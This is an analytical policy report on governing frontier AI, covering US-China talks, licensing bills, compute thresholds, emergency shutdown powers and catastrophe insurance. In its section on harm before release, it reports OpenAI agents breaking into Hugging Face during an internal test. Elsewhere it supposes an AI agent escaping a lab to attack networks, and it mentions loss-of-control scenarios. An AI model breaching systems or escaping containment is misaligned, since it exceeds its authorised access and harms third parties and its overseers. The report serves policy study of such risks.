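No agreement between the United States and China currently limits what either may train or deploy. They have opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. The first exchange took place in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), while China refers to artificial intelligence.

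Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also saw no reason to open American work to China while the United States led by a year or more.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they settled on similar tests, they would have the beginnings of a shared requirement for deployment. However, China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention this work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds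 that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning, or what should happen after one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

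The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. No written statement from the talks contains this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The governments would first have to define a "major" operation and decide how much a human has to do, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy the promise as worded.

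The military promise has only two of the four parts of a condition, a trigger and a requirement, and both are vague. It has no agreed evidence or consequence. Each government can use its own spies to look for violations, but would struggle to find out how another country's commanders make decisions. So p in the deterrence model is probably low, and the promise will hold mainly if both governments already want humans in charge.

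The incident channel could be useful even without verification. If an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and attacks an American network, a quick warning might keep Washington from treating it as an act of war. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, compares the channel to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He thinks the United States and China still need common criteria for when to send a warning and how to respond. But the channel relies on each side to report its own accidents, and a government hiding a forbidden project would have a strong reason not to report an accident in it.

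The Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the Chinese and US governments had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. There seems to be no public account of what it produced. A few days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would turn the dialogue towards deployment conditions, but the governments would still need some way to check that developers on both sides met them.

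### Preparing to slow down

IFP wants the US government to develop verification technology before the government needs it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would form a consortium with industry to build and try out the technology. The consortium would offer prizes, set up hardware on which researchers could test their designs, and coordinate the construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would work on ways to monitor AI computing in other countries without their consent. IFP also wants the government to use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare for verification.

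It would slow down only research that crossed a risk threshold set in advance. Companies would then have an incentive to move staff and chips to serving customers or to safety work. IFP argues that the public may otherwise demand a much blunter measure after an accident, such as a ban on new data centres.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, goes further. It offers four ways to slow American developers, which it calls tentative:

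- a temporary pause, under which companies would spend all their compute on serving existing models to outside customers
- minimum shares of compute for serving customers (say 70%) and for safety research whose results they publish (say 25%)
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a limit on the risk of catastrophe that each company may create, estimated by outside assessors

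A company with 100,000 chips could complete a 10^26-operation training run in 29 days if it used all of them. If minimum shares for other uses left only 5% of the chips for improving its models, the same run would take 579 days. But the company could double its research capacity by passing off 5,000 research chips as serving customers, and it would still be using 65% of its chips for customers. Auditors would therefore have to measure the shares to within a few percentage points, and the line between the categories is not always clear. For example, an outside firm could buy access to the model, use it to generate training data and sell the data back to the company. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy such data or to train on their customers' data, and would have auditors with employee-like access check compliance with both rules.

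A rule on shares also does not require the model that customers use to be safe. If the developer's newest model fails the weapons test, it should not count towards the 70%, and the developer would have to serve an older one.

The limit on risk comes closest to what regulators want, since it would let a company move fast if it could show that this was safe. The proposal gives about 1% a month for each company as an example, for a risk that includes AI permanently taking power from humanity, and acknowledges that this is enormously high compared with the standards for aircraft. The limit also depends on assessors agreeing about a probability that nobody knows how to measure. A hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, whereas a rule on compute shares would treat all developers alike.

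Critics of a slowdown first object that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the lead that Trump described will shrink. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. This holds only as long as Chinese progress depends on American work, so the argument weakens as China gets closer to the frontier.

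Scher and Thiergart concede to critics that the United States could regulate its own developers for a while without an international agreement if it could hold its lead through chip controls and strong protection of model weights. They would still start preparing for an agreement, because most of the tools take years to build.

Other doubts are political. According to VOA, Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a treaty with inspectors is unlikely under his administration. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in The Straits Times, does not expect any summit to change America's basic choice to compete with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could delay even those.

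Chip controls may add to that distrust. The same IFP report recommends both tightening them and preparing verification with China. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the US rule on renting chips remotely took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Controls make verification easier by keeping most advanced chips in a few countries, but they give China less reason to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers use its chips, it could replace some of its broad export bans with conditions on use. China would then get something in return for its openness, and American companies would sell more chips.

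The trade depends on technology that neither government has yet tested against a serious attempt to cheat. IFP's verifiable data centre would be a good place to test it. American engineers could build the centre in the United States and invite others to try to run a forbidden job there undetected. This would need no treaty, and even if the engineers failed, both governments would learn which promises they could not yet check.

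## Legal permission to deploy

Inspectors and evaluators can find that a model failed the weapons test, but they need legal authority to keep it off the market. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model. China requires providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register first, though the assessment mostly covers forbidden content.

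In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for licensing the most capable models. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that capabilities spread quickly when others copy or steal a model. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and an authority to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing deployment or even development. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities.

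### What a licence can attach to

A legal licence is permission from a public authority, unlike the signed file that unlocks an AI chip. Depending on the law, an applicant needs one for a model, a company, a computing service or a shipment of chips.

| Licence for | Who applies | What the applicant must show | What refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer, for each new model | Test results and safeguards for that version | Stops that model but not the developer's others |
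| The developer | The company, every few years | Competent staff, good security and sound procedures | Stops all the company's covered work |
| The compute provider | The cloud company or data-centre owner | That it checks large customers and can cut them off | Stops it renting out large amounts of compute |
| The chip | The exporter or owner | Who will use the chips, and where | Stops the shipment, or the chips themselves if they have licence meters |

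A model licence fits the weapons test best, because the authority can refuse the version that failed without affecting the developer's other products. A developer licence covers what can't be learned from testing a model, such as whether the company protects its weights and reports accidents. But withdrawing a developer licence would shut down every service the company runs, so an authority would hesitate to do it over one bad model. Aviation regulators use both kinds, certifying each aircraft design and, separately, each airline.

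Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, combines the two in her proposed National AI Charter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years. Developers of high-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Many of the conditions, such as a union seat on the board and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, have little to do with safety tests. Requiring Congress to approve each large company would also make those charters political decisions.

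The United States already licenses chip exports on a large scale. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), records released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its shipments. At 32 chips per copy, the approved chips could run about 27,500 copies of the example model. As with the remote-access rule, approval does not depend on whether the models are safe.

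### Cloud companies and their customers

Many developers rent their computing power, so a government could also work through the companies that supply it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how these companies could protect developers' models and data, keep records of large computations, help verify customers' claims, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks have comparable duties to know their customers under anti-money-laundering laws.

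A cloud company already records how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. In the weapons-test example, it could ask for the model's licence before renting out 1,000 chips to serve it, and end the rental if the authority withdrew the licence, all without reading the customer's data. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower scheme that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs.

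These checks work better for training than for deployment. In the running example, the 10^26-operation training run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which few customers could rent without attracting attention. One copy of the finished model runs on 32 chips and uses about 23,000 chip-hours a month, so its operator looks like many ordinary customers.

A developer could also split a large deployment among several suppliers. It might rent 100 chips from each of ten companies and run three copies on each batch, or 30 copies in all, compared with 31 on a single cluster of 1,000. The copies don't need to exchange data, so splitting them up loses almost no capacity. The suppliers would have to report to a common authority for the split to be noticed. And when a developer runs models in its own data centres, as Google and Meta do, it would be responsible for checking itself.

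### Which developers and models a law covers

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models to cover, and some have added a test of the developer's size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

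California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require disclosure, and neither requires developers to get approval before deploying a model.

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It also applies from 10^26 training operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and has three tiers of duties.

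| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor each year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

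The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a large developer's auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, while a very large developer's verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough. A large developer could therefore set a lenient standard for the weapons test and still pass its audit.

Size thresholds spare small companies, but they can miss a developer that has no product yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that had spent $3 billion on a model for internal research and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's June framework would cover that company because its threshold is more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

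A threshold in dollars also moves with prices. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed in the running example, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halved, the threshold would double to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and some models would no longer be covered even though their capabilities had not changed.

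### How training thresholds lose their grip

Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations fails the weapons test, and a developer wants the same capability without crossing a legal threshold on training compute. The developer could let a smaller model work longer on each answer. If using ten times as many tokens per answer makes up for a tenfold cut in training, 2 × 10^25 operations are enough. That ratio is an assumption and will vary by task. The extra computing doesn't count toward the threshold because it happens after training.

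The developer could also wait. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for training to a third each year, as in the low estimate that Barnett cites, the same capability would take about 2.2 × 10^25 operations after two years.

*Distillation*, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one, can need far less. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A student model with 10^10 parameters that learns from 2 × 10^12 tokens therefore needs

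6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

The example model would use another 4 × 10^23 to write those tokens, for a total of 5.2 × 10^23. A cluster of 1,000 chips could do this in about 50 days. The student would usually be weaker than its teacher, but it might keep the skill that worried the regulator.

| Route to the dangerous capability | Training compute | Over 10^26 (California, New York)? | Over 10^25 (EU)? |
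|---|---|---|---|
| Train the original model | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Use ten times as much inference | 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Wait two years for better algorithms | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Wait two years and use more inference | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Distil the original model | 5.2 × 10^23 | No | No |

Some lawmakers have tried to close these gaps. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order against one model to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the bill lets officials only raise its compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so they could exempt ordinary models that grow past it but could not lower it to cover dangerous models trained with less compute.

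A law could define frontier models by what they can do. A bill from Senator Mark Warner (U.S. Senate, 2026) would cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department choose "capability or other thresholds". Such definitions can cover small, distilled models. But a developer must first test its model to learn whether the law's testing requirements apply.

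*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) acknowledges the weaknesses of compute as a measure but still recommends it as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, an authority can check it fairly cheaply, and the filter spares most developers any further work. The paper recommends using compute to pick models for closer examination, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. This works best if officials can also add models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, though someone still has to look for those exceptions.

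### Approval before release and power to block afterwards

Under an approval rule, a developer cannot release a model until the authority agrees. If the authority can only block models, the developer may release one unless officials make the case for stopping it. The choice of rule determines who bears the burden of uncertainty, because a poorly understood model can go on sale only under the second rule.

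In a simple example, twenty new models appear in a year and one is dangerous. Reviewing each before release takes 30 days, so the 19 safe models lose 570 days of use in total. Without prior review, the dangerous model is in use for 45 days before officials notice and stop it. If the review would have caught it, requiring approval is worth the delay when one day of the dangerous model's use does more harm than the good done by about 13 days of a safe model's use (570 ÷ 45). If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the model, and the case for requiring approval becomes much stronger.

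In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes regulating AI on the model of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Developers above a compute threshold would have to let a qualified outsider test each model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

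The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with members of Congress would give the government less power than this comparison suggests. According to Baker Botts, a law firm, officials could block a model only if they could foresee it soon causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research would not be a ground for blocking. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the government, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince the regulator before its plane carries passengers.

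The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for harm but lets the Commerce Secretary act without a judge. If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets a chance to respond first, unless the danger is too urgent.
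2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must by then have made a full written finding and issued a final order.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

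A developer that defies an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully face up to ten years in prison. The prison term matters because a company taking in $100 million a day might choose to pay the civil penalty and keep defying the order. The order also binds anyone who knowingly joins in the forbidden activity, which could include a cloud company that keeps hosting the model.

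A bad score on the weapons test would not necessarily justify an order, because the danger must be present or impending. A developer also doesn't have to wait for its verifier before launching. The verifier reports at least every six months, so a model could appear between two reports. The bill forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, and the penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day. Although this resembles a licence requirement, a company with a dangerous model could complete the statement truthfully, because it lists owners, offices and contact details.

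The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government step in later still, once a serious incident had occurred. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a newly launched model, though officials could change it.

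Warner's bill would require developers to register a frontier model and give its weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers who didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The agency could find a danger in those 21 days, but access alone would not give it the authority to stop the release.

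Senate negotiators have discussed going further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would create a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the developer challenge that decision in court. The negotiators had not decided how much power to give the government or who would run the tests.

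### The EU's powers and the state of the American bills

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk, but does not need the Commission's approval to launch a model. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

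The Commission can use these powers without waiting for an emergency. It can order mitigation when its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can act against a developer that breaks its duties even if no harm has occurred. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

No American proposal had become law by early December 2026.

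| Law or proposal | How the government could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission restricts, withdraws or recalls it | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department asks a federal judge | Private draft |
| Senate draft | The government blocks release, subject to challenge in court | No published text; talks stalled in September |
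| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security orders a shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
| Warner's bill | Daily fines if the developer skips the 21-day preview | Introduced in the Senate |
| National AI Charter | Officials refuse a charter or the release of a high-risk system | Framework, not yet a bill |

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Lau and colleagues report that her version would add audits of research in which AI systems help build their successors, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including risk disclosure and outside audits.

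Ted Lieu, the main sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz has since said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

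Bills that don't pass by January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. So a licensing law probably needs either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support. Mollenkamp reports that Trump has so far ordered only voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

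Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Models that cause harm before release

A rule that covered only public release would not have applied to the most serious incident of the summer. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test, so a regulator with the power to refuse a launch would have had no application to consider. The agents ran on a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), and one of the models was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast.

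Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill might not cover it. The bill defines an incident as something that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to systems that companies offer to others. A government lawyer could argue that the breach fell outside red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the test stopped being controlled when the agents entered another company's systems. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could settle the testing question by limiting the exemption to events that stay inside the test environment.

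Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act also cover a company's internal use of AI. The Act requires developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, so poor monitoring delays the report. The Hugging Face breach would probably have required a report, but it is unclear whether it would have justified an emergency order. To issue one, the Secretary must find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

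European law has a related gap in its coverage of internal deployment. The AI Act's preamble says the duties for models should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a test falls within this exception, though that would be harder to argue once the agents had broken into another company.

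Moving the gate earlier creates a problem of evidence, because a regulator can't ask for the results of a test before allowing the test.

| When the developer needs permission | Evidence available | Would the rule have applied in July? |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Security plans and results from earlier models | Yes, but before anyone knew what the new model could do |
| Before risky tests or wide internal use | Isolation of the test environment, monitoring, early test results | Yes |
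| Before public release | Full test results | No |

The permission before testing should therefore depend on containment. In the weapons-test example, the developer would show that the test machines cannot reach the internet, that staff can stop every agent at once, and that someone reviews the logs while the test runs. Outsiders could check all this in days, well before they could judge the model. Release to customers would still depend on the full test results. Requiring both permissions would add work, but only for developers whose models could do serious damage during a test.

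### Capture, delay and vague standards

Critics of licensing fear *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Large developers might support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or persuade officials to supervise them less strictly. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published in June, and Anthropic has written a bill. Both companies know more about frontier models than most lawmakers do, so their advice is useful but hard for lawmakers to check.

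High thresholds address the worry about small rivals fairly well. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would work only with companies that had spent at least $10 billion in three years. Lenient verification is harder to prevent, because each developer hires its own verifier and has a reason to pick a lenient one. Verifiers would have to be independent of the industry and could lose their licence if models they approved proved unsafe. But the bill would make them immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing their licence after something had gone wrong.

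Officials could also use licences to help or hurt particular companies. The Commerce Department, which several of these bills put in charge, has already faced suspicions of favouritism over chips. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

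Anthropic's draft guards against favouritism by requiring a judge's order, but this could be slow, because a court may need days or weeks to understand a technical case. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order takes effect at once, while ordinary court review has to wait for a final order, so a Secretary could stop a favoured company's rival for up to 45 days on weak evidence. A sensible compromise would let the order take effect immediately and bring it before a judge within a few days.

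Delay is a stronger objection to prior approval. If a developer replaces its best model every four months, a 60-day review would take up half of each model's time as its best. Amodei complains in the same essay that medicines typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and warns that AI will overload it. Reviewing a model needn't take nearly so long, because evaluators can start during training and concentrate on what has changed since the last version. A legal deadline would help too, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens when the authority misses it. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through when the agency is understaffed, while automatic refusal would let officials stop a company by doing nothing.

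The hardest question is what standard a model has to meet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected damage would be $30 billion, and the model would fail. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The standard also allows a greater risk to the public when the model is more profitable or more useful to its customers.

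A fixed pass mark on the weapons test would be much more predictable, but developers could train models specifically to pass it, and a pass would provide no evidence about dangers the test leaves out. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to develop standards alongside the power to enforce them. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and requires them to review the rules every year. If Congress created a licensing office before there were usable standards, its staff would have to refuse nearly everything, approve nearly everything, or rely on their own judgement about each company.

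## Insurance and liability as conditions

A regulator that can't decide how safe a model must be could leave part of the decision to an insurer, which loses money if it misjudges the risk. The law would make developers pay for the harm their models cause and forbid them to deploy a model without insurance. The insurer would estimate the risk, set a premium and add its own conditions. In the weapons-test example, it might cover the model only while the developer keeps the tested filter switched on. If no insurer offered a policy the developer could afford, the developer could not deploy the model.

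Drivers already face an insurance requirement. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for cars in 1927 and that every other US state except New Hampshire eventually followed.

### Developers that cannot pay

Liability alone works poorly when the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm to the public is $100 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. It would turn down a $30 million safeguard that eliminated the risk. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*.

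Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even greater.

Insurance makes the developer pay for the risk every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. If full cover costs $100 million a year without a safeguard and almost nothing with it, the developer saves money by buying the safeguard for $30 million. Trout (2024) adds in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger. With insurance, they would pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own.

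The largest AI companies could pay a claim of several billion dollars themselves. The risk that a developer cannot pay the damages it owes (being "judgment-proof") matters more for smaller developers and for the very worst disasters.

### What the cover would cost

The starting point for the price is the expected loss:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

The premium also covers the insurer's expenses and profit, but the largest cost may be keeping $100 billion available to pay a claim. If the investors who supply that money want an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, the insurer has to pay them $5 billion a year, fifty times the expected loss. Insurers usually keep this cost down by using the same capital to back many unrelated risks, but that helps much less when one claim could use up all of it.

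The 1 in 1,000 probability is also uncertain. If an insurer thinks that 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 are equally likely, the expected losses are $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, which average $370 million. Trout notes that insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, probably because the insurer with the lowest price has often underestimated the risk.

Correlated losses can make insurers stop offering coverage altogether. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same model, each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of it, and one insurer covers them all. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million. If they all come from one fault in the model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer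 needs about 77 times as much money in reserve. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Allen quotes, says insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Insurers can protect themselves by limiting what they pay, but this also weakens their interest in safety. A safeguard that halves the 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss saves the public an expected $50 million a year. An insurer that covers only the first $500 million saves

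0.0005 × $500 million = $250,000.

If a compulsory policy had a low limit, the insurer would have little reason to insist on a safeguard that cost the developer millions. The policy would give victims some money but do little to prevent a disaster.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI in 2025 against nine standard criteria for insurability. Allen reports that it failed three outright, including the requirements that the largest possible loss be limited and that the insurer be able to learn what the customer knows. Past losses also vary too much for insurers to base a price on them, ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

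### The Price-Anderson Act

American utilities faced the same problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when no private insurer would cover a reactor accident at a price the utilities could afford. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which limits plant owners' liability to the public and requires them to carry coverage up to that limit.

| Tier | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
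| First | The plant's insurer | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all large reactors, after an accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
| Above both | Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

The amounts per site and per reactor come from the federal regulations in the eCFR, and the total assumes 95 reactors, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) counted. The owners may also have to pay a surcharge of up to 5%. With the full surcharge, the first two tiers total about $16.3 billion, consistent with the "more than $16 billion" in the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the second tier at about $13 billion, which is too low under the current rules.

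The second tier is money that reactor owners promise to pay after an accident. Each owner would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year for one accident, so the whole industry would supply at most $2.3 billion a year and need more than six years to pay the full amount. Each owner has to show annually that it could pay its share, for example with a bond or a bank's letter of credit.

Nuclear plants in the US must have insurance as a condition of their licence. The owner gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a copy of its policy with a certificate from the insurer, and the NRC can suspend or revoke the licence if the cover is inadequate. Even before a plant is finished, a company that stores nuclear fuel there needs $1 million in cover. A law on AI could likewise require insurance before risky tests, so that the policy would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

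Nuclear insurers had too few accidents to learn from, so they had to work out how an accident might happen and inspect the plants. American Nuclear Insurers sells the $500 million policies, and Trout reports that the company's engineers regularly inspect plants and share their reports and recommendations with the owners. The company has a monopoly on this cover, so an owner that dislikes its advice can't switch to a more lenient insurer.

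The utilities also buy insurance from a mutual that they own. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When managers at one utility ignored the institute's warnings, it went to the utility's board and the NRC, and the chief executive lost his job.

An AI version would have far fewer companies to share the cost. If the six that signed the White House accord each promised $158 million, they would raise $948 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to promise $2.5 billion, which is a large but not absurd sum for the biggest developers.

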